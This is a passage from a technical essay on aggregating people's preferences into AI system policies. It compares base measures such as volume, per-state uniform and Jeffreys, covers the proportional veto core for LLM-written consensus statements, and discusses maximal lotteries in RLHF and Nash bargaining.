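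That policy is also ambiguous. In the branching example, the most random choice at each step is to go Left or Right with equal probability, so r = 1/2. Making the whole sequence of actions in a round, or trajectory, as random as possible gives a different r. The entropy of a trajectory is the entropy of the first choice plus r log k, because the system makes a second choice only after going Right. This is highest when all k + 1 possible trajectories are equally likely, so r = k/(k + 1). With k = 10, an even split between Left and Right gives 2.66 bits per round, while going Right with probability 10/11 gives 3.46.

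Using the entropy of the occupancy frequencies gives a third answer, r = √k/(1 + √k), which is 0.76 for k = 10. The same problem arises with the van. Its decisions are most random at p = 1/2, but its behaviour per hour is most random at p = 0.38, because each round takes two hours and leaves less time for further decisions.

Jaynes shows that for repeated coin tosses, maximizing entropy over whole sequences gives the same result as maximizing it for each toss separately. If we know only the expected number of heads, both methods give independent tosses with the same probability of heads. They agree because every toss has the same two possible outcomes, whatever happened before. In a decision process, an early action can change how many options come later, so the two methods can give different results.

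The highest-entropy policies are easy to confuse with the measures because they equal the measures' averages. In the branching example, the average of r is k/(k + 1) under the volume measure and 1/2 under the per-state uniform measure. However, the max-quantile rule selects the median, which for the volume measure with k = 10 is 0.933, while the average is 0.909.

### Fisher information and the Jeffreys measure

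The most promising way to get a measure without privileging any coordinates comes from information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space and defines distances between them. These distances are based on Fisher information, which measures how easily an observer can detect a small change in a distribution from samples. For a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 1/2 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. An observer needs to see about 17 times as many decisions to tell 50% from 51% as to tell 1% from 2%.

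The Jeffreys measure has a density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, here 1/√(p(1 − p)). With several free probabilities, the Fisher information is a matrix and the density is proportional to the square root of its determinant. We can think of the measure of a region as the number of policies in it that an observer could tell apart with a fixed amount of data. The Jeffreys measure puts 6% of its weight on values of p below 0.01, compared with 1% for the uniform measure.

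The recipe's main attraction is that it gives the same measure in any smooth coordinates. Describing the van by y instead of p multiplies the Fisher information by the square of the rate at which p changes with y. Its square root is then multiplied by the absolute value of that rate, which is exactly how a density has to change to describe the same measure.

A uniqueness theorem also supports treating Fisher information as special. Suppose that whenever a system turns on a lamp, it tosses a coin to choose between two shades. The result of the toss gives no information about how often the system turns on the lamp, so recording the shade should not make two policies any easier to tell apart. The statistician Nikolai Čencov proved that the rule based on Fisher information is the only rule for local distances, up to a constant factor, that passes every test of this kind. This rule is a Riemannian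 metric called the Fisher metric. *Extending the Fisher metric to density matrices* describes the result in terms of monotonicity: the Fisher metric is the only one under which randomly processing the outcomes never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.

Čencov's theorem is about distances, and it does not prevent duplicate actions from changing the measure. Splitting one action into two by a fair coin places the old policies inside a larger space without changing the distances between them, but that space also contains policies that use the two versions in every other proportion. In the branching example, the policies that use all k versions equally often form a line from Left to Right, and the halfway point along it is r = 1/2 for every k. This line has no volume when k is greater than 1. The Jeffreys measure is spread over the whole space, most of which lies near Right.

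It is also unclear why influence should depend on what an observer can detect. The shades of a lamp can be easy to tell apart even when nobody cares about the differences. Distinguishability matters to a statistician estimating p because it determines what they can learn from the data, but the resident and the neighbour care about how often the van goes out.

The Jeffreys measure also loses volume's guarantee that some policy has a rank of at least 1/e (about 0.368) for everyone. In the example of ten people who each dislike a different action, taking every action equally often has a rank of 0.387 for everyone by volume, but only 0.34 under the Jeffreys measure, and no other policy does better for the worst-off person. The guarantee can fail because the Jeffreys density is highest at the edges of the simplex, so it is not log-concave.

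### Policies are conditional distributions

Čencov's theorem is about a single probability distribution, but a policy is a table of distributions, one for each state. Lebanon (2012), in *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry*, notes that the theorem does not apply to such tables and that researchers had been choosing metrics for them without theoretical support. Lebanon extends the theorem by requiring distances to stay the same when we split outcomes at random and when we split the conditions, which for a policy are the states.

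Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014), in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, found a gap in this extension. When Lebanon's operation splits a state, it divides that state's row of probabilities among the copies, so the rows no longer sum to 1 and the result is not a policy. They replaced it with an operation that copies the whole row. If every state gets the same number of copies, the only metric that passes the test, up to a constant factor, is the equally weighted sum of the Fisher metrics of the separate states. If some states get more copies than others, no metric passes.

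For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and a modeler splits A into two states that differ only in name, with the policy acting the same way in both. A change to the policy in A now appears in two rows and counts twice, while a change in B still counts once, so no constant factor can correct both.

Weights on the states solve this problem. If A has a weight of 0.6, its copies can share that weight, and the distance stays the same. Montúfar and colleagues prove that the weighted sum of the Fisher metrics is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that varies continuously with the weights and respects every way of splitting states and actions. The theorem does not specify the weights, but a natural choice is how often the system visits each state. Montúfar and colleagues credit Sham Kakade with introducing this version to reinforcement learning, as part of a method for training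 policies.

We therefore have two Jeffreys measures for policies, one that weights states by visits and one that doesn't. Both are independent of the coordinates. In the branching example, the unweighted version treats the first choice separately from the choice of version, so the density of r is proportional to 1/√(r(1 − r)) and the median is 1/2 for every k. In the weighted version, the state after Right has a weight proportional to r. Distances in that state shrink by a factor of √r, and it has k − 1 free probabilities, so the density of r gains a factor of r^((k−1)/2). It becomes proportional to

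r^(k/2 − 1) · (1 − r)^(−1/2),

which has a median of 0.953 for k = 10. This is also the result of applying the Jeffreys measure to the probabilities of the k + 1 trajectories.

The table compares these measures with the two from earlier sections. Its last two columns show how often a 10% minority gets what it wants under the proportional veto core.

| Base measure, k = 10 | Right-probability selected by the max-quantile rule | Right, if 10% want Right | Left, if 10% want Left |
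|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, weighted by visits | 0.953 | 75% | 0.2% |
| Volume | 0.933 | 79% | 1% |
| Jeffreys, unweighted | 0.5 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Per-state uniform | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

When two people disagree, the visit-weighted Jeffreys measure favours Right even more than volume does. Its factor of r^((k−1)/2) is weaker than volume's r^(k−1), but it also concentrates weight near r = 1. The unweighted version is symmetric between the two sides, but it puts so much weight near the two extremes that minorities get less than their proportional share. A group with 10% of the people gets only 2.4% of the rounds.

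### What metrics on policy space are for

Montúfar and colleagues recommend visit weights when the problem provides a natural distribution over states, and equal weights when reordering the states in any way leaves the problem unchanged. They do not claim that any one of these metrics is correct. In a worked example, they compare how quickly learning approaches the best policy under different weights. Kakade's choice, which weights each state by how much it contributes to the objective, is fastest if the best action beats the second best by a similar margin in every state.

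This is a good reason to use visit weights in training, but not in aggregation. Montúfar and colleagues note that the metric affects how fast learning proceeds, but not which policies are stationary points of the learning process. A poor choice of metric in training therefore only wastes computing time. In aggregation, a metric that supplies the base measure helps determine which policy a group ends up with, and the speed of learning has no bearing on whether that policy is fair.

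More recently, Milosevic and Scherf widened the choice by deriving distances on the occupancy polytope from a convex function, whose curvature at each policy determines how far apart nearby policies are. One function they discuss is the negative of the average entropy of the system's decisions, weighted by how often the system visits each state. The curvature of this function gives Kakade's metric, and they connect the function to the penalty that several standard training algorithms use to keep each update small.

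Using the negative entropy of the occupancy frequencies instead gives the Fisher metric on the frequencies themselves. The resulting measure is the same as the visit-weighted one in the branching example but not in the van example. When the resident and the neighbour disagree, the van is out 25% of the time under the max-quantile rule if the measure comes from the frequencies, 29% if it is the visit-weighted Jeffreys measure, and 33% if it is the unweighted one. All three measures come from Fisher information and none depends on the coordinates. They differ in what an observer is assumed to see, which is a random hour for the first, the van's decisions over a fixed number of hours for the second, and a fixed number of decisions at the depot for the third.

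### Coordinates and descriptions

The ten versions of Right show that a coordinate-independent measure can still depend on how the modeler lists the actions. The per-state uniform measure passes that test but fails when the modeler splits states.

Suppose Right has only one version, and the modeler treats odd-numbered and even-numbered rounds as different states. The system itself is unchanged, and people still care only about how often it goes Right overall. Under the per-state uniform measure, the share of rounds that go Right is now the average of two independent uniform numbers, which is more likely to be near 1/2. Under the proportional veto core, a 10% minority now gets its way 22% of the time instead of 10%. If the modeler uses 100 states instead, by repeatedly numbering the rounds from 1 to 100, the minority gets its way 46% of the time. The volume measure gives the same figures,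 because the policy here doesn't affect how often the system visits each state. The two Jeffreys measures also concentrate around an even split as the number of states grows.

Defenders of a unique measure can reply with Jaynes's treatment of Bertrand's question. Jaynes treats every detail the problem omits as a symmetry that the measure has to respect, but anything the problem does specify can legitimately affect the result. On this view, a designer who lists ten shades of light has posed a different problem from one who lists a single shade, so they can get different measures without paradox. If the number of shades is supposed to be irrelevant, the designer should say so, which narrows the choice of measure.

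The reply shows that there is no contradiction, but it assumes that the problem has a definite answer. In Montúfar and colleagues' result about unequal copies, no metric satisfies a reasonable list of symmetries. Jaynes also wants people with the same information to reach the same answer, but two designers who know the same facts about a lamp can still list different actions. They can't determine which list to use by learning more about the lamp.

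## The case for choosing the measure by agreement

If two designers know the same facts about a lamp and still list different actions, the people who will live with the lamp could decide which list to use. On this view, the base measure is chosen by agreement rather than derived from a theorem. The measure determines how much influence each group gets, so the people it affects have to find it acceptable.

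Chooi and colleagues defend a version of this view for written statements. They consider a group that wants one text expressing common ground on a disputed subject, when a language model can write any number of candidates. They define the proportional veto core relative to a distribution D over statements, which serves as the base measure. D gives every possible group of voters a "yardstick for how much influence each of them deserves", so Chooi and colleagues conclude that the voters must broadly accept D.

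Their theorems hold for every D. To find a statement in the core, up to a small tolerance, they draw a batch of statements from D and have randomly chosen individuals take turns striking them out, as in Mueller's procedure. The size of the batch depends on the tolerance and the desired confidence, but not on D or the number of individuals. The method therefore works equally well whether D is fair or unfair.

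### What the weights decide

When a dispute is between two kinds of statement, we can find the core by adding two numbers. A group can block the kind it dislikes if its share of the population plus the weight of the kind it prefers is more than 1.

Suppose a language model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. The minority can block the insult if it makes up more than 1% of the population. A 51% majority that slightly prefers the insult can't block the neutral summaries, because its share of the population plus the probability of the insult (0.51 + 0.01) is far below 1. Chooi and colleagues contrast this with the Habermas machine, a system for helping groups find common ground that Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. The machine chooses between statements by the Schulze rule, which compares options in pairs and ignores duplicates.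 Under that rule, the 51% majority gets the insult if everyone regards the neutral summaries as interchangeable.

The minority is protected because the model rarely writes insults. If the model wrote insults half the time, the 51% majority could block every neutral summary, since 0.51 + 0.50 is more than 1, and only insults would remain in the core. Chooi and colleagues take the insult's low weight as a sign that it is a fringe statement. But a low weight can also work against a minority, because a model may rarely write a statement that acknowledges a small group's grievance. If 10% of people want that statement and it has a weight of 1%, the other 90% can block it.

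The weights matter most when the population is evenly divided. Suppose there are two statements and half of the individuals prefer each. With equal weights and no tolerance, both statements are in the core, because 0.5 + 0.5 does not exceed 1. If D gives one statement 50.1% of the weight, its supporters can block the other, so only the first remains in the core.

Chooi and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that finding the core can require many samples from D. Such examples also create a problem for anyone who wants the public to approve D. People would have to read nearly 700,000 sampled statements to learn with 95% confidence which of the two had the extra tenth of a percentage point. They could approve D without noticing the tilt that decides the result. A tolerance of one percentage point keeps both statements in the core under any tilt up to that size, but then we need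 another way to choose between them.

Chooi and colleagues use another example to argue that a uniform D can be a bad choice. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Of 100 individuals, 99 like only the number 0 and one likes only the number 1. A single point has no length, so the uniform distribution puts all its weight on the numbers in between, which nobody likes. Chooi and colleagues warn that many rules would then ignore both of the options that matter, and could even select a number that nobody likes. Under their definition of the core, nobody can block any number, because the set of numbers that anyone prefers to a given number has zero length. If D instead puts half its weight on each endpoint, the 99 can block everything except 0.

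This example is stronger for text than for policies, because returns that are linear in occupancy frequencies have no such flat stretches. For policies, the problem is milder and takes the form of saturation.

### Neutrality between options

Chooi and colleagues also discuss neutrality in the voting-theory sense, which concerns options rather than individuals. A rule is neutral if relabelling the options does not change which one wins. They argue that any neutral rule must implicitly weight the options equally, and must therefore use the uniform distribution on a continuum.

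Even for a finite list, this is true only of rules that weight the options. Plurality voting, which elects the option with the most first-place votes, is neutral and gives the options no weights.

Neutrality does not single out a uniform distribution on a continuum. Relabelling a finite list permutes its items, which leaves equal weights equal. But a permutation of the interval from 0 to 1 can stretch the bottom third over the bottom two thirds and squeeze the rest into the top third. A measure unchanged by this permutation would give the bottom third and the bottom two thirds the same weight, which the uniform measure does not. No probability measure on the interval is unchanged by every permutation.

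We could instead let D move with the options, so that an insult keeps its 1% whatever its label. The rule is then neutral for every D, however lopsided. Neutrality between options excludes either every measure on a continuum or none of them, depending on how we read it, so a group still has to choose the measure itself.

### A language model as neutral ground

Chooi and colleagues suggest that a language model's output might often be neutral enough to serve as D. They favour a base model, which has been trained only to continue text and not yet to act as an assistant. They cite work by David Rozado in which base models seemed more politically moderate than the assistants built from them.

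Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this suggestion in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They sampled documents from the training data of three openly documented model families and used other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents used to train base models took a political side, but among those, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. In the data used for later training, the ratio was at least 4.5 to 1. This supports Chooi and colleagues' comparison, but it doesn't show that the base model is neutral.

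Ceron and colleagues also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, each worded in 72 ways. The base version of the model OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction as its later versions, but more weakly. Its positions on eight policy issues correlated at about 0.9 with those in its training data, although this does not prove that the data caused them. The weaker lean is hard to interpret because base models follow instructions poorly and answer inconsistently, and a model that answered at random would appear centrist on this test.

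A moderate average would not be enough in any case, because the core depends on how much weight D gives to each side. Suppose a model wrote left-leaning and right-leaning statements in the 1.77 to 1 ratio found in OLMo 3's main training data. Left-leaning statements would then have 64% of the weight. If 37% of the population preferred them, that group could block every right-leaning statement, whereas supporters of right-leaning statements would need more than 64% of the population to block the left-leaning ones. A ratio of 1.77 to 1 is therefore enough to let a minority overrule a majority, though models may not write statements in the proportions of their training data.

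Chooi and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect evidence. They drew 100 synthetic adults at a time from personas based partly on US census data. A language model wrote one statement for each persona on a given topic, then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. D gave each statement equal weight. Each voting rule chose a statement using only 20 of the personas and 20 of the statements, and the researchers judged that choice against all 100 of each.

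A statement's score is its critical ε, the smallest tolerance at which no group can block it. A score of 0.28 means that some group's share of the population and the share of statements it prefers add up to 1.28. A model wrote common-ground statements given the topic but no information about the voters. On abortion, these statements scored 0.0103 on average for the general population, 0.0185 when all the voters were progressive and 0.2775 when all were conservative. With the conservative voters, a statement taken at random from the whole pool of personas did better, at 0.1360.

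The gap was smaller on some topics, such as healthcare, where the uninformed statements scored 0.0080 for the general population and 0.0050 for conservatives. The veto procedure, which strikes out statements one by one, kept the average score on abortion at 0.0013 for conservatives even though it used only the small samples.

This experiment tests statements written by a model, but it doesn't test the model's output as a choice of D, which was always the collection of persona-written statements. The model was a fully trained assistant, not a base model, and a language model also played the conservatives. Still, the middle ground the model wrote on abortion was close to what simulated progressives would accept and far from what simulated conservatives would. Conservatives would have good reason to object to a proposal to measure their influence by that model's output.

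Choosing a model does not fix D, because the output also depends on instructions that somebody has to write. Ceron and colleagues consider real political neutrality impossible for language models, since giving every opinion an equal chance could mean giving one to defenses of Nazism. If they are right, somebody has to decide which opinions get weight, and using a model only hides that decision.

### Statements from randomly drawn individuals

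Another proposal, illustrated by the experiment's D, is to draw a person at random and have a model write a statement from that person's point of view. This is appealing because each person contributes equally to the measure.

However, it counts the size of a group twice. Suppose 60% of people belong to one camp and 40% to another, and everyone prefers all the statements from their own camp to all those from the other. The larger camp has 60% of the population, and its statements have 60% of the weight. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the larger camp can block everything the smaller camp writes. Any majority, however narrow, can do the same.

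The smaller camp keeps some influence over which of the majority's statements wins. If its members agree on how to rank those statements, they can block all but the third they find least objectionable. With a split of 90 to 10, the minority can remove only the 11% of the majority's statements it likes least. The experiment's prompt reduced this problem by asking each persona for a statement that would bridge different viewpoints, so D consisted of attempted compromises. The problem would be worse if D consisted of people's sincere first choices.

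For policies, first choices make a very poor measure. Suppose 60 residents want the delivery van to go out as often as possible and 40 neighbours want it to stay at the depot. If D consists of everyone's favourite policies, it puts 60% of its weight on "always send" and 40% on "never send". Sending the van half of the time has a rank of only 0.4 for the residents, because it beats only "never send". "Always send" has a rank of 1 for the residents and 0.6 for the neighbours, because ties count towards a policy's rank and 60% of D is "always send" itself. The max-quantile rule therefore chooses "always send". Under the volume measure, the same rule would send the van a quarter of the time.

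The composition of the sample matters too. Chooi and colleagues sorted their 815 adult personas by keywords and counted 431 (53%) as progressive and 255 (31%) as conservative. The sorting was rough, but a conservative could fairly ask why this pool should set the measure.

People would also have an incentive to change who is in the pool. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summary of a paper by the institute's Seth Baum, warns that people might try to manipulate the values an AI system aggregates by changing who makes up society, in the extreme case through fertility policy or genocide. Milder methods, such as recruiting sympathetic participants, already work in ordinary votes. They work better when D also comes from the participants, because each recruit adds both a vote and some weight.

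### Weights proportional to utility

Chooi and colleagues' last proposal is to give more weight to statements that people value more. Each individual i has a utility function u_i, scaled so that its total over all statements is 1, and the weight of a statement m is the average

D(m) = (1/n) Σ u_i(m), summed over the n individuals.

This measure puts weight on the options that matter. In the example with the numbers from 0 to 1, it would put 99% of the weight on 0 and 1% on 1. A group also needs more members to block a statement with high total utility. If a majority ranks one statement first and that statement has more than half of all the utility, only that statement is in the core. Chooi and colleagues present the measure as a way to combine the order of people's preferences with their strength.

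Ranks were supposed to avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences, but this version of the core does compare them. When people are evenly split between two options, it selects the option with the higher total of scaled utilities. Suppose Ann's utilities are 0.9 for statement a and 0.1 for statement b, and Ben's are 0.4 and 0.6. The average weight of a is 0.65, so Ann can block b and a wins. If we add 2 to both of Ann's utilities and rescale them to a total of 1, they become 0.58 and 0.42, the average weight of a falls to 0.49, and b wins. But adding a constant to Ann's utilities doesn't change what she wants or which gambles she would accept.

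The necessary information is also hard to get. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that data on which of two responses people prefer generally can't show which response has the higher total utility, because two populations can produce the same pattern of choices while differing in how much they care. Asking each person for more than one comparison can help under some assumptions, but no amount of data can determine where to set the zero of Ann's scale.

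On a continuum, the proposal also requires choosing a base measure first, because scaling each person's utility to a total of 1 means integrating it over all the options. In the van example, suppose the resident's utility is the share of hours the van is out, and the neighbour's is the maximum share minus the actual share. If we integrate with the volume measure, the utility-based D is the volume measure again, and the max-quantile rule has the van out 25% of the time. If we integrate with the per-state uniform measure, the van is out 31% of the time.

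### Who would choose

Each of these proposals has a flaw that some group could reasonably object to, which strengthens the case for asking the groups. But Chooi and colleagues do not describe how to find out whether a D is broadly acceptable, or what to do if it isn't.

If the designer chooses the measure, nobody has agreed to it, although the designer can at least publish the choice. A majority that chooses the measure can remove the protection that the veto core was meant to give. For example, a 51% majority that puts 99% of the weight on the statements it prefers can block everything else.

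The obvious remedy is to require unanimity. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Social Mechanism Design*, quote the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who saw that choosing rules for choosing rules leads to an infinite regress and turned to unanimity to stop it. Buchanan did not want unanimity for everyday decisions. According to The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017), he thought that people choosing a constitution would weigh the risk of making it easy to pass decisions they oppose against the risk of making it easy for others to block decisions they want.

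The base measure involves the same trade-off. If one kind of option has a weight of 70%, its supporters can get their way with just over 30% of the population, while their opponents need more than 70%. People who expect to be on each side equally often have no reason to want either kind to have more weight, but those who expect to be on the same side every time want their side to have as much weight as possible.

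Unanimity also needs a default, since some measure has to apply if the group fails to agree. People who prefer the default can then block every alternative, so if a designer proposes volume "until the group agrees on something better", volume may become permanent.

### Moving the dispute back a step

Critics can object that agreeing on a measure is no easier than agreeing on a policy. They are right when two people want opposite things and already know the options. For every compromise between them, there is a base measure that selects it, so bargaining over the measure is the same as bargaining over the policy.

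Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, takes the regress seriously. He notes that procedures can be more numerous and more complex than the options they choose between, so a group that can't agree on a procedure is unlikely to agree on how to choose one. He proposes that each person name the procedure they consider right and that the group adopt the outcome that the largest number of those procedures produce, which avoids having to choose a single procedure.

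This can settle a dispute over base measures that a vote on measures would not. In the branching example with ten versions of Right and the max-quantile rule, suppose 40% of people consider volume the correct measure, 35% the per-state uniform measure and 25% the unweighted Jeffreys measure. No measure has a majority, but the last two both select an even split between Left and Right, so 60% of people support a measure that selects that split.

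Policies are a difficult case for this method, though. Most pairs of measures select slightly different policies, and Dietrich's rule counts Right-probabilities of 0.933 and 0.953 as different without considering how close they are. He defends the rule only for problems where the group should not assume in advance that some options are closer together than others, but policies plainly can be close together. Taking closeness into account would require a distance between policies, which people could dispute just as they could dispute the measure.

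Dietrich also admits that people can easily manipulate the method by naming a procedure because it favours them. With base measures, anyone can name one that selects exactly the compromise they want. If people are self-interested, a vote on measures therefore becomes a plurality vote on policies.

Abramowitz and Mattei think the fear of regress is exaggerated, because people's views about rules are not arbitrary and hardly anyone holds conflicting principles for choosing policies, choosing rules and choosing how to choose rules. They look for the decision that the most people will accept. In one of their models, a person accepts a decision if they like either the outcome or the rule that produced it. If the majority gets the outcome it wants and the minority considers the rule fair, everyone accepts the decision, even though they don't agree on either the outcome or the rule.

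This is a realistic account of how a base measure could win acceptance. The residents might accept the measure because of how often the van goes out, and the neighbours because they think it treats both sides fairly. The account fails if people care only about outcomes. In a choice between two options, majority rule then guarantees acceptance by only half of the group, and no other method guarantees more. Maximizing the number of people who accept is also a poor way to choose a standard meant to protect minorities, because it gives up a small group's acceptance whenever that gains a larger group's.

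People are most likely to agree on a measure when the agreement covers many future decisions and they can't tell which side they will be on. A group can't set weights for policies that nobody has thought of yet, so it would have to agree on a rule for producing a measure, such as "use volume" or "draw a person at random and ask what they would propose". The rule also has to cover the list of states and actions. Otherwise, even if the group agrees on volume, the designer can still shift the result by listing more shades of light.

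## The case for rules that need no single base measure

A group that can't agree on a base measure can use a rule that doesn't need one. Three well-known rules use information other than ranks. Maximal lotteries use majorities between pairs of options, Nash bargaining uses each individual's gain over a fallback, and relative utilitarianism uses where a return falls between an individual's worst and best returns. In the branching example, none of their results depends on how many versions of Right the modeler lists.

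### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in majority comparisons. For each pair of options x and y, we count the individuals who prefer x to y and subtract those who prefer y to x, which gives the margin M(x, y). The distribution p is a maximal lottery if

Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y, summed over all options x.

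For a finite list of options, such a distribution always exists, and a linear program can find it. If one option beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. The lottery mixes options when majorities form a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Ana prefers red to blue to green, Bob green to red to blue, and Carla blue to green to red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two to one, so every colour gets a probability of 1/3.

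Adding exact duplicates of one option doesn't change the probabilities that a maximal lottery gives the others. If options a and b each have a probability of 1/2 and somebody splits b into several identical versions, a keeps its 1/2 and the versions share the rest. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove that, under some mild background conditions, only maximal lotteries have both a strong form of this property and the property that if two groups would separately choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they merge. No rule that selects options without assigning them probabilities can have both properties. The proof concerns finite lists of options where nobody is indifferent between any two, so it does not carry over directly to policies.

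In the branching example, the person who wants Left and the person who wants Right cancel out, so every margin is zero and every value of r ties. If a third person prefers one direction, that preference breaks the tie and the system always goes that way.

### Maximal lotteries in training

Developers usually train language models on people's comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pointed out that such scores cannot represent cyclic majorities, where most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Also, if raters split evenly between two responses, a small error in the scores can make the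 trained model give the same one almost every time.

They proposed self-play instead. The system produces several trajectories, a preference model compares each pair, and a trajectory's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They proved that the method needs only one policy, playing against itself, and that the average of its successive versions approaches a maximal lottery.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this method on a small language model, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons of three colours. Two fifths of the simulated population ranked red first, green second and blue third, and three fifths ranked blue first, red second and green third. RLHF produced a model that nearly always answered red, although a majority ranked blue first. When they removed green, which nobody ranked first, RLHF produced blue. Self-play produced blue both times, and on circular preferences like Ana's,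 Bob's and Carla's it produced each colour about a third of the time. This confirms the theory for one prompt with three possible answers, which is far from open-ended text.

Maximal lotteries also have a guarantee about total utility. Halpern and colleagues report that, when everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people choose fairly reliably, the worst-case loss under maximal lotteries is at most about half that under standard reward learning. No rule that uses only anonymous comparisons can do better in the worst case. But the guarantee assumes a common scale of utility, which maximal lotteries do not use.

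These methods compare single responses or trajectories. Comparing whole policies can give a different result, so a designer who avoids choosing a measure still has to choose what people compare. Suppose there are three actions. One individual values a at 1, b at 0.1 and c at 0. Another values c at 1, b at 0.1 and a at 0, and a third cares only about b. When they compare single actions, b beats both a and c by two to one, so the maximal lottery always plays b. But a policy that plays a and c half the time each gives the first two individuals 0.5 on average instead of 0.1, so when they compare policies, it beats "always b" by two to one.

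The training set-up can also determine the kind of rule without anyone intending it. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies several models that each learn from their own annotators while observing one another. In each round, a model moves towards responses that its annotators prefer to those of a "challenger", with a penalty for moving away from a "reference". The challenger and the reference can each be fixed or an average of the models' current behaviour.

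| Reference | Challenger | Collective result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Fixed | Cardinal: the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards |
| Average | Average | Ordinal: approximately a maximal lottery, averaged over the rounds |
| Fixed | Average | No single rule: the models generally keep different policies |
| Fixed | Fixed | None: each model learns alone |

In Vojnović's example, a central model has a quarter of the influence, and its annotators strongly prefer response A to B, with a reward of 6 against 0. Two other models share the remaining influence, and their annotators mildly prefer B, with a reward of 1 against 0. Under the cardinal rule, A wins by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Under the ordinal rule, a preference can count for no more than a certain win, which is 0.5 better than an even contest, so A gets 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13. The mild preference for B wins 73%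 of comparisons, which is 0.23 better than even, so B wins with 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17.

Under both collective rules, a model's weight is its share of the network's attention divided by the strength of its penalty. Technical settings can therefore make influence unequal even without a base measure.

### The cost to minorities

If 51% of people want Right, the maximal lottery always goes Right, and the other 49% get nothing. Likewise, it always chooses the insult that a 51% majority slightly prefers to a neutral summary. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the maximal lottery neglects the minority and is unstable, since the outcome reverses completely when a few people change sides.

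*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under a model of random rankings, a response that beats all others is unlikely to exist, so training towards a maximal lottery would usually keep several responses in use. But the rankings of two opposed camps do not fit this model, and mixing responses does not ensure that a group's share of the probability matches its size.

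Random dictatorship does ensure this. It draws one individual at random and adopts that person's favourite, so the system goes Right with a probability equal to the share of people who want Right, for every k. But it can miss compromises. Suppose two people each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a third option at 0.9. Random dictatorship gives each an expected value of only 0.5. Kim and colleagues show that no method can learn random dictatorship from pairwise comparisons alone, because populations with different favourites can produce identical comparisons. Their method estimates which population shares are consistent with the data and chooses a policy that is at least weakly proportional to them.

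### Nash bargaining

Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, begins with a fallback, the outcome if there is no agreement. If d_i is individual i's return under the fallback, the rule considers the policies that leave nobody worse off than the fallback and chooses the one that maximizes

∏ (J_i(π) − d_i), the product over all individuals.

Doubling one person's rewards doubles the product for every policy, and a constant added to them cancels when the fallback's return is subtracted, so neither changes which policy is chosen. Added constants can change the choice only when the product uses raw returns instead of gains over a fallback, so only that version is open to the objection of Alamdari and colleagues, who reject methods based on Nash welfare because they depend on such changes. The rule is also practical to compute, because the logarithm of the product is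 concave on the occupancy polytope.

Suppose each person's fallback in the branching example is their own worst return. The gains are then r and 1 − r, and their product, r(1 − r), is highest at r = 0.5 whatever k is. If a share x of a larger population wants Right, the rule selects r = x, so a 10% minority gets the side it wants 10% of the time, whichever side that is. In the earlier example with 99 people who want action a, one who wants b and 98 actions that nobody wants, b gets 1%, compared with about 49% under the Borda rule by volume.

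The protection extends to every group. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies the rule to a model that writes a statement word by word, and uses a version of the core that needs no base measure. A group with a share s of the people blocks a policy if every member would be better off controlling a share s of the probability and getting no value from the rest.

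No group can block the Nash policy π when utilities are measured as gains over the fallback and are never negative. The policy π maximizes the sum of the logarithms of people's gains, so a small move towards any other policy π′ cannot raise that sum. This means that the ratio of each person's gain under π′ to their gain under π averages at most 1. If a group with share s of the population could block π, every member's ratio would exceed 1/s for some π′, and the group alone would push the average above 1. In the paper's experiment, which used a small tree with four steps and three choices at each, the Nash policy stayed unblocked however polarized the simulated people were, while the policy with the highest total utility became easy to block.

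The difficulty is that the result depends on the fallback. No single policy in the branching example gives both people their worst return, so the system could not carry out the fallback that produced r = 0.5. If the fallback is an actual policy, such as going Right 20% of the time, any change makes somebody worse off, and r stays at 0.2. If the fallback is to switch the system off, and this is worth 0.4 to the person who wants Right and nothing to the other, the rule selects r = 0.7. Whoever sets the fallback can therefore choose the compromise, just as whoever sets the base measure can. Unlike the base measure, though, the fallback is sometimes a matter of fact, because there may be a fact about what would happen without an agreement.

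Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, also object that Nash bargaining does not maximize any social preference that satisfies the standard axioms for choosing between gambles. In the branching example, "always Left" and "always Right" both have a product of 0, but an even mixture has a product of 1/4. Under the axioms, a mixture of two equally good options cannot be better than both. Anyone who thinks taking turns is fairer than always serving the same person will reject the axioms here rather than Nash bargaining.

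### Relative utilitarianism

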